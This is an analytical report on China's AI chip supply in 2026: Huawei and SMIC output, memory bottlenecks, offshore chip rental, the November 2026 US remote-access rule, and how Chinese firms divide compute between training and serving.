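Huawei's revenue forecast provides a rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from customers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That averages $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT sells for about $20,000, so either most of the chips are much cheaper or Huawei will be paid for fewer than 1.5 million in 2026. The 950DT was only due in the last quarter of 2026, so many 950DTs may not reach customers until 2027.

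The figure of 3.5 million is therefore plausible for a broad definition of AI chips but too high for the kind that could train a large model. Subtracting the million made abroad leaves 2.5 million, close to the columnist's 2.6 million and not far above DIGITIMES' count. 钛媒体's demand figure of 4.2 million is less certain, because nobody can observe demand directly and orders may overstate it, as with Nvidia's workstation cards.

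Chip counts also don't reflect large differences in speed. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the peak computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in the year. The amount is still substantial within China, at about 870 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with the roughly 1,400 EFLOPS that the industry ministry's figures imply the whole country added in the year to June.

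### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory limits the supply of training chips more than anything else does. Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted in 经济观察报, ranked it ahead of advanced chip manufacturing as the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for Huawei. Its estimate for 2026 shows where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese-made memory |
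| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of Huawei's output thus consists of chips designed for prefill. Companies may also use some of them for training, since the 950PR has the same processor and links as the 950DT and training is mostly compute-bound. But some training steps, such as updating the parameters, move a lot of data for little arithmetic, and Huawei recommends the 950DT for training.

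The 910Cs depend on a stock that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory have 96 GB each instead of the announced 144 GB. At 144 GB, the same memory supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips. Importing more is difficult because Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have already booked nearly all of the 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to Lin. Chinese designers will depend increasingly on CXMT. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

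### SMIC's production lines

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of the advanced chips that Chinese companies design. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* that it ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and that its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. These figures cover all its products, including simple power and controller chips, which were in unexpectedly high demand. Its total capacity equals roughly 500,000 standard 12-inch wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated that only about 60,000 of those would be for advanced processes in 2026, and called that estimate conservative.

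Huawei's 950 would need only a modest part of SMIC's advanced capacity. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. TrendForce estimates that only around 20% of chips made on SMIC's newest processes are usable, which would leave 28 good dies, enough for 14 finished chips at two dies each. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then take about 6,400 wafers a month, or 11% of SMIC's advanced capacity. This calculation ignores losses in packaging and the fact that not every advanced line can make the 950. Even so, Huawei would probably run short of memory well before it ran short of wafers.

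Smaller designers struggle to get production capacity. Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Enflame's competitors and makers of phone processors all want the same lines, and the columnist in 钛媒体 says Huawei has 43% of the main one. (The column equates this share with 15,000 of 70,000 wafers, which is 21%, so its allocation figures are not very reliable.) Lin said almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027 had already been promised to customers, and new capacity would come mainly in the second half. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said popular equipment took 16 to 24 months to arrive.

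Large AI chips use up this capacity quickly. A supply-chain source told 经济观察报 that SMIC's yields were close to ideal for small dies but would take time to improve for large ones. Makers test each chip and sell those that miss the top specification as slower versions.

### The end of the TSMC route

Until November 2026, some Chinese AI chip designers could have their chips made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Under American rules, any chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or below was presumed to need a licence, but a manufacturer could clear a design itself by verifying that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

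On 19 November, a new rule closed that route for companies headquartered in China. TSMC told staff to halt the affected orders unless the customer had a US licence. Without one, Chinese designers can generally use only TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and their chips may not include high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also suspended some supplies. Production can continue for designs that the US government has already classified as uncontrolled, but those are mostly chips for phones and other devices.

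The million foreign-made chips in China Money Network's total are the most exposed. Any that went through the transistor check were modest designs compared with an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. They were more likely to serve models than to train large ones, so losing them would mainly reduce the supply for inference. Orders already completed will soften the effect in 2026.

Moving a design to SMIC takes months. Each factory has its own design rules, so engineers have to rework the layout, wait for a trial batch and let customers test the result. Kunlunxin was already moving production from Samsung to SMIC in the summer, according to 钛媒体. The companies now switching will join the queue just as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of 2027 Nvidia budgets* (2026) relayed the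 news of that shift from Reuters. Wu told investors he expected 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years yet for computing power in China.

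## Training on rented chips abroad, and the US rule against it

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips in another country to train a model, then bring the finished parameters home to serve users on whatever chips they had in China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly did so in 2025, and in 2026 Tencent reportedly leased about 100,000 chips from Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for renting on that scale.

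### How the renting works

A company from outside China buys and owns the servers and installs them in a data centre, often in Singapore or Malaysia. The Chinese customer typically signs a long lease, as TechSpot describes, and runs its training software there over the internet. The connection to China doesn't have to be especially fast, because all the heavy traffic stays between the chips inside the data centre. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can send in about 13 hours. The finished parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up 1 terabyte when stored as 8-bit numbers, and the same line can send them back in 13 minutes.

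This was legal because American export law covered the chips but not their remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent an H100 that it was not allowed to buy. TechSpot says the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 would have treated such leases as violations, but the government never enforced it. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed only the House of Representatives by mid-November 2026, ABC News reported.

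Renting and smuggling may sometimes have overlapped. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If some of those chips did reach China, estimates overstate Chinese capacity abroad and understate it at home.

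### Alibaba and ByteDance in 2025

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that training abroad had increased steadily since April, when the United States restricted the H20, according to OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the move "an obvious choice" for companies that wanted to use the best chips legally.

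Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance answered the newspaper's questions, according to Oninvest's *Alibaba and ByteDance move AI training overseas*. How much training they moved is unclear. TechSpot reported that "portions" of the large training runs for Qwen and Doubao were taking place abroad, so both companies may have kept much of their training in China.

Reports differ on which chips the Chinese companies used abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, while TechSpot names the H100 and older A100 families. TechSpot is more likely to be right, because Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and an operator in Malaysia that could buy H100s had little reason to install a chip with 15% of their arithmetic speed. Semafor may have confused the chips in the data centres with the H20, whose restriction prompted the move.

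The loss of the H20, a chip best suited to inference, pushed training abroad, probably because companies had planned to meet growing demand from users with more H20s. Without them, they had to serve more users with the chips they already had, including some that could have been used for training. Renting chips abroad let them keep training without taking chips away from users. This explanation is based on the timing, but it fits what Martin Lau told Tencent's investors in May 2025 about saving the higher-end chips for training.

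DeepSeek was an exception. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and could still train in China, people familiar with its operations told the Financial Times.

### The leases of 2026

Tencent's lease with Oracle is the largest one reported. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays the terms from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter:

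- about 100,000 advanced chips of a kind not available in China, in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia
- a five-year term and a total price of about $7 billion, with about 30% paid in advance
- Tencent's largest overseas lease with an American cloud provider

The price works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour. The headline of *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) puts this at 43% below the standard rate for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. Neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting. The low price might mean the chips are a few years old, but a customer that rents 100,000 chips for five years and pays $2.1 billion in advance could also expect a large discount on new ones.

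If the chips are as fast as H100s, they could in theory train a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 19 hours, at 40% of their peak speed. Frontier training runs are much larger, and a cluster spread over several sites would be hard to use for a single run. Even so, the lease would let Tencent do several big training runs and many experiments at once. Tencent's executives said the computing power would go first to training bigger Hunyuan models and then to running them, and that Tencent Cloud might later rent it out.

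Besides renting from local companies in Southeast Asia, ByteDance rented from Nscale, a British cloud company. ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to Nscale's filings. The filings are stronger evidence of renting than an anonymous source, but the sales figure doesn't establish how much of the capacity ByteDance used for training.

Tencent's leaders have since discussed the practice openly. When Lau spoke about the new American rule in November 2026, he described renting computing power abroad as something Chinese companies did. There is therefore no longer serious doubt that companies rented chips abroad, but it is still mostly unknown how many they rented and how much of their training they did there.

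### Why much of the serving stays in China

Once a model is trained, a company can run it anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* points out that companies can load parameters trained abroad directly onto servers in China. They could also answer Chinese users' requests from Singapore, but they have several reasons not to.

The main legal obstacle is China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which restricts sending personal data abroad. Since 2024, a company that sends out the data of more than a million people in a year has generally needed a security assessment by the internet regulator. Training on public text involves little personal data, and a company can filter the text before sending it. Serving involves far more, because people type their names, medical questions and work documents into a chatbot, and a service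 with tens of millions of users would constantly have to send this material abroad. Training on customers' own data has to stay in China for the same reason.

Using a data centre abroad adds little noticeable delay for most uses. Singapore is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, and a signal in optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to go there and back. On real cable routes it might take 100 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice. An agent that made twenty requests one after another would take about two seconds longer, or less if it ran in the same data centre as the model. Live voice conversation is more sensitive to delay, and congestion on international lines can make delays longer and less predictable.

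Companies also get more from their best chips by using them for training, since Chinese-made chips and H20s are good enough to serve many models. China's ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, reported by Tom's Hardware, encourages the same split.

These reasons apply to users in China. For customers in other countries, a data centre abroad is often closer and raises fewer problems with Chinese data law.

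### Capacity at home and in total

Renting chips abroad makes it easy to misread how a company divides its computing power between training and serving. Suppose a company starts with 100 units in China and uses half for training. Demand for serving grows, so it expands to 150 units in China, uses nearly all of them for serving, and rents 80 units abroad for training. Later it loses the rented chips and moves some of its chips in China back to training.

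| Situation | Serving in China | Training in China | Training abroad | Serving share in China | All training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips in China | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| With rented chips | 135 | 15 | 80 | 90% | 95 |
| After losing them | 105 | 45 | 0 | 70% | 45 |

When the company starts renting chips abroad, serving rises from 50% to 90% of its capacity in China, but its total training almost doubles. When it loses the rented chips, its training in China triples, from 15 units to 45, but its total training falls by more than half. In both cases, someone looking only at data centres in China would be wrong about whether the company's training had risen or fallen.

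The numbers in the example are invented, but Tencent's lease is large enough for this to matter. If Oracle's 100,000 chips match the H100, their combined peak arithmetic speed equals that of about 670,000 H20s, or about half of the 1.3 to 1.4 million H20s that all Chinese companies probably bought. Even if each rented chip did only three times the work of an H20, as in the serving tests with DeepSeek's models, the leased chips would do the work of 300,000 H20s.

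From April 2025 until the new US rule, more training abroad could therefore have made up for any training lost at home because chips were used to serve models instead. A chip shortage affected the split between training and serving by giving companies a reason to do them in different countries.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed its writing, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Its stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other restricted countries to train advanced models on American chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

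The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, but it still doesn't treat the renting itself as an export. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into any data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to a significant volume of computing power. An operator also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving such companies after the chips have arrived. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

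A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by signing the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used since the first chip controls. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

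At 40% of peak speed, a cluster at the threshold of 760 H100s could train a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about 104 days. A run needing ten times as much computation would take nearly three years, so the threshold rules out frontier training but allows experiments and smaller models. Tencent's 100,000 chips would be about 130 times the threshold if they match the H100.

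A company that instead rented 700 chips at each of twenty data centres could use them for separate experiments or for serving, but they would be a poor substitute for one large cluster. Training a single model across the sites would be slow, and the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to the bureau on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites.

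The rule also adds a separate licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption doesn't cover serving Chinese customers.

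| Operator receiving new chips | Chinese customers above the threshold | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia | No | No, but monthly reports |
| American company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, because of the customers |
| British company in Britain | Yes | Yes, because of the customers |

Oracle, for example, may be able to ship chips to its own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, but not if it intends to use them for Tencent's lease.

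The restriction on Chinese customers exempts commercial recommender systems, which use AI chips to choose which videos or products to show. This matters to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions. Some checking is necessary because an operator can't tell from the type of chip whether a customer is running recommendations or training a language model.

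The rule formally removed most of the Biden-era scheme, including its export category for model parameters. A Chinese company that trained a model abroad before losing access to rented chips can therefore still bring it home and use it in China.

### When the rule took effect

The official text makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which was scheduled for 19 November. Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published that day. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said the rule took effect immediately on 16 November.

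| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The bureau makes the text public |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, and new shipments it covers need a licence |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies end |

Johnson's account and the official text also differ on who gets the 90 days. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have that long to obtain licences. Under the official text, the 90 days apply to data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before publication. Chip sellers don't get the 90 days, though some shipments already on their way qualify for a separate 30-day allowance.

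Existing leases are therefore not exempt, however many years they have left. An operator that wants to continue a lease after 17 February must obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't order operators to disconnect customers on that day, but a cloud company that depends on buying new Nvidia chips could hardly risk losing access to them to keep one customer.

Lawyers may challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier leases "contestable", and Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow data centres to go to other countries because China would take them all, and threatened "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. Case-by-case licensing,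 however, implies that at least some leases could continue. EconoTimes reported that Beijing called the controls "economic coercion".

### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

On Tencent's results call on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Lau said the rule would set everyone in China back, that training would suffer, and that Tencent's next model might take longer. He expected Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually and all Chinese AI companies to depend on them in the long run (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

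Lau was much more confident about inference, which he said Chinese suppliers could fully support because Tencent's models were so efficient. James Mitchell said Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent would have imagined a year earlier, and that the company kept adding capacity from domestic suppliers. He had not yet seen any harm to the cloud business.

Tencent had good reason to reassure investors about its revenue, most of which depends on serving users rather than training the next model. Its admission that training would suffer is more credible than its reassurance because the admission did not help calm investors. If both are right, the rule will reduce training while serving continues to grow, and inference would take a larger share of Tencent's total computing power even if the company moved no capacity from training to inference.

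Alibaba was more cautious about its cloud business. On 19 November, Eddie Wu told investors that the new export rules would affect its products and services in 2027 and that supplies were uncertain. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% that year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter and 45% in the one before, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

Wu also said Alibaba might lower its overall investment plan and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. That target is equal to more than four fifths of the combined capacity of the Chinese facilities that Everlyn and colleagues mapped. Alibaba plans to build data centres abroad as well as in China, so a lower target wouldn't necessarily mean less building at home. Wu kept the goal of more than $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030, which suggests he expects the rule to slow the business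 for a year or two without changing its long-term prospects.

The two companies' statements conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchell was describing what Tencent had seen so far and Wu was forecasting the following year. Alibaba's cloud growth also comes partly from AI companies that rent its chips for training and inference, so a shortage of training chips reduces its sales as well as delaying its own models.

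### The 2027 budgets

Two weeks later, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported this on 2 December, citing four people familiar with the matter (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). None of the three companies responded to Reuters' questions.

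Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source. It was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips, rentals and related hardware, and would move most of it if it lost all access to Nvidia chips. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware overseas, but Reuters gave no amount for Alibaba or ByteDance.

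| Company | Where it may spend more in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame; Huawei is likely to remain its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip subsidiary |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon |

Finding enough suitable Chinese chips will be difficult. Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, would buy about 110,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, the version meant for decode and training, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. That is about a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are also looking for more chips, and the same US rule has restricted Chinese designers' manufacturing abroad. Some of the redirected money will probably go to chips that can serve models but are poorly suited to training large ones, and some may remain unspent.

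Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. The Tencent forecast seems to conflict with Mitchell's statement on 18 November that quarterly cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027. Tencent may have revised its plans since the call, or payments for earlier orders may keep cash spending high even as new orders fall.

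The three companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much money to move. Smaller companies had less time to wait. Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned of much longer gaps between major releases if it lost its computing power abroad.

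## What is known about how firms divide their computing power

The 2027 budgets indicate roughly what the companies want to buy, but not how much of it will train models. The direct evidence on that is mainly remarks by people who run or use the chips and the financial accounts of two start-ups. The best-known remark suggests that Alibaba had little computing power left over for research. By contrast, the accounts show that both start-ups spent several times more on developing models than on serving them.

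### What Lin Junyang and other researchers said

On 10 January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, whereas "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

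Lin was in a position to know, but "delivery" can include more than inference. He contrasted it with research, not with training. His team also made models for particular customers, including a small one that phone manufacturers had asked for, and training those models could count as delivery too. He gave no percentages, and it is unclear whether "our" meant the Qwen team, Alibaba or Chinese developers in general. The summary in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) gives the broadest reading, presenting his remark as a comment on China's computing resources.

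Serving was probably the largest part of this delivery work, given how fast use was growing. But Lin did not say that training had shrunk, and his team had been short of chips for research long before the boom in token use. In the same talk, he recalled that around 2023 Qwen tested its pre-training ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the chips to run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

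Researchers interviewed anonymously in November 2026 gave a more mixed picture, 财经网 reported. Three of them worked at large companies:

- One could use more than a thousand chips at peak times but always wanted to run more experiments. For large-scale ones, he thought even ten times as many chips might not be enough.
- Another said his team had enough for now, though not enough to have AI systems improve themselves.
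- The third had a few hundred chips for daily use and sometimes had to queue. He said the team developing the main model had enough, but that he had recently had fewer of Nvidia's newest chips.

A researcher at an independent model company was much worse off, and sometimes spent half a day getting one or two servers for an experiment. He said his company could still train a new model by putting all its chips into one run, but the whole schedule would slip if that run failed.

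These are only four people, and researchers nearly always want more chips. Still, their accounts suggest that large companies had kept enough capacity to train their next models, and that chip shortages affected experiments first. One of the large-company researchers said he chose H20s for some validation tasks because those tasks would use only about 40% of a newer chip. Some H20s are therefore used for research, even though the chip is better suited to serving models.

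### Who gets chips first at Tencent and Alibaba

In May 2025, as described earlier, Martin Lau told investors that Tencent put advertising and recommendations first and the training of language models second when allocating chips. Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* reports that he told investors that November that when chips were short, Tencent used them itself rather than renting them out. He added that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage, but that Tencent had enough chips for its own models. If so, the 2025 shortage mostly affected Tencent's cloud customers and did little harm to its training.

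Tencent kept to this policy until the middle of 2026. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that managers said on the second-quarter call that they could resell, at a profit of more than 30%, computing power they had paid for months earlier, but would not. Tencent changed course one quarter later. Ma Huateng said it had allocated more computing power to selling access to models and renting out chips, which had helped cloud revenue grow faster. Lau said outside customers would get part of the newly added capacity.

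Revenue from model access more than tripled from the second quarter to the third. Revenue from chip rental grew by more than 30%, but 卫夕指北 reports this as growth over the previous quarter and 智东西 as growth over a year.

This reallocation moved capacity from Tencent to its customers, which doesn't show a shift from training to inference, because customers can train models on the chips they rent. Tencent didn't say which of its own uses lost capacity, if any did. James Mitchell told investors that the number of tokens a fixed set of chips could generate had risen dramatically in recent months. 卫夕指北 thinks these efficiency gains left Tencent with spare chips, and that the company also wanted to show investors a return on its spending. The new US rule can't have caused the reallocation, because the quarter ended on 30 September, seven weeks before the rule took effect.

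Some evidence also suggests that Tencent was training more at the time. The final version of Hy4, released on 4 November, had the same number of parameters as the August preview but much more pre-training and later training, according to IT168. Tencent's research and development expenses rose 42% in the third quarter, to 32.4 billion yuan.

Tencent's accounts allow a rough check because the company reports its profits with and without its new AI products: Hunyuan, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the programming tool CodeBuddy and the WeChat assistant Xiaowei. In the third quarter, these products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan but gross profit by only about 2 billion. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing a service, which normally includes the chips used to answer users. The other reduction of about 13 billion yuan must have come from expenses such as research, salaries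 and marketing.

WorkBuddy's revenue was running at about $500 million a year in November, or roughly 0.8 billion yuan a quarter. Adding that to the gross loss gives a direct cost of about 3 billion yuan, or more if the other products also had large revenues. Tencent may have booked the cost of serving free users as marketing instead, but the whole company's marketing expenses were only 12.1 billion yuan and rose just 6%. Developing these products therefore probably cost Tencent more than serving them did, though much of the development cost went to staff rather than chips.

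Alibaba has said less, but its plan to reserve T-Head's best chips for its own model development and close partners suggests that it also wants to protect training. Both companies' policies are consistent with Lin's remark if each company sets aside chips to develop its next model and uses most of the rest for serving. But a stated order of priority doesn't show how many chips each use gets.

### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

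MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed the actual amounts they spent on computing in the accounts they published for their stock market listings. Epoch AI extracted these figures and compared them with an estimate for Anthropic, the American developer of Claude.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million | $4.1 billion |
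| Inference compute | $38 million | $9 million | $2.7 billion |
| Inference as a share of the two | 21% | 5% | 40% |
| R&D compute as a share of all expenses | 45% | 59% | 42% |

According to their listing documents, MiniMax spent almost four times as much on R&D compute as on inference, and for Z.ai the ratio was about twenty to one. These figures are the strongest evidence against the idea that all Chinese developers had devoted most of their computing power to inference. Listing documents have to be accurate, and neither company had an obvious reason to understate its inference costs.

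The Anthropic figures are less certain. They come from a December 2025 story in The Information about the company's projections, which put revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%. Epoch AI treated the remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference, though some of it may have been for other things, such as customer support.

Even so, Anthropic probably spent a larger share on inference than either Chinese start-up, although it could buy or rent the best chips. A high inference share is therefore not unique to China and can occur without export controls.

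The absolute amounts fit Lin's comparison better than the shares do. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. An American company could give a much larger share of its computing power to inference than a Chinese rival and still have far more left for research. These figures don't show how Alibaba compares with American companies of similar size, such as Google, which also run large cloud businesses and popular apps.

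### How much goes to final training runs

The start-ups used most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of those runs and divided it by the companies' disclosed spending on R&D compute. Because a company pays for most of the work before it releases a model, the estimate compares twelve months of each company's spending with that company's releases in a twelve-month period starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, Epoch AI used spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models released in 2025. For Z.ai, both periods began one quarter earlier.

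The cost of each run comes from this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumed that H800 chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that utilisation, the share of its peak speed a chip actually reaches, was 15% to 35% in pre-training. It assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently.

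Training the model used in earlier sections, which has 30 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens requires 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run takes about 3 million chip-hours and costs about $6 million. The most favourable assumptions lower the cost to about $3 million, and the least favourable raise it to $15 million. Epoch AI therefore ran the calculation 50,000 times with different combinations of assumptions to get a range of results.

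| Company | R&D compute spending | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because the calculation still includes the research behind them.

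Companies that follow the leaders may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for those leaders. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai, however, had nearly the same share as OpenAI, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Epoch AI's two sets of figures don't quite agree. One gives MiniMax $141 million of R&D compute for twelve months, and the other gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. For Z.ai, subtracting one figure from the other leaves only $33 million for the second half of 2024, compared with $183 million for the next six months. Epoch AI may have mislabelled a period or used different definitions. Z.ai's figure also covers only fees paid to outside suppliers, so its true spending was higher. Correcting these problems would probably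 raise the estimates of total R&D compute and make the final training runs' share even smaller.

A company that needs more chips for serving can free only a limited number by cancelling final training runs. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs in a year, while it spent on inference at an annual rate of about $51 million. To double its serving without getting more chips, it would also have had to cut its experiments.

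### How the balance changed in 2026

The 2025 accounts predate the surge in demand from agents. Z.ai's results for the first half of 2026 show how quickly the balance between training and inference could change. The table is based on *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). The cost of cloud services is calculated from their revenue and gross margin, and the 2025 research figure from the growth rate.

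| Z.ai, million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Cost of providing models through the cloud | 29 | 622 |
| All research and development expenses | 1,595 | 2,131 |

Z.ai's cost of serving its models rose about 21-fold, even though the company said it had cut its cost per token by about 80% since the start of the year. Its research and development expenses rose by a third. In 2025, about five sixths of those expenses went to computing. If that share held in 2026, inference accounted for roughly a quarter of Z.ai's spending on computing, up from 5% a year earlier.

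Z.ai therefore spent a much larger share on inference while also spending more on development. It is less certain that it got more computing power for development, because chips became much more expensive. 财经网 reported that by November 2026 a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips cost five times as much in China as it had at the start of the year. Rental prices had probably risen too, so spending a third more may have bought much less than a third more computing power.

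MiniMax's accounts suggest a similar rise in inference. Its cost of sales rose from about $27 million in the first half of 2025 to $96 million in the first half of 2026, judging by the revenue and gross margins reported by 财经网. 财经网 also reported that MiniMax's users consumed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January.

### Why start-ups may differ from hyperscalers

In 2025 much of the inference on Z.ai's models ran on customers' chips. In the first half of that year, Z.ai earned 84.8% of its revenue from models installed on customers' servers. Public-sector customers preferred this arrangement for privacy, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Customers who ran the models themselves paid for the chips and electricity, so the cost of answering their requests never appeared in Z.ai's accounts. A year later such installations brought in 13.5% of revenue. Part of the rise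 in Z.ai's serving costs may therefore come from use that moved from customers' servers to its own cloud.

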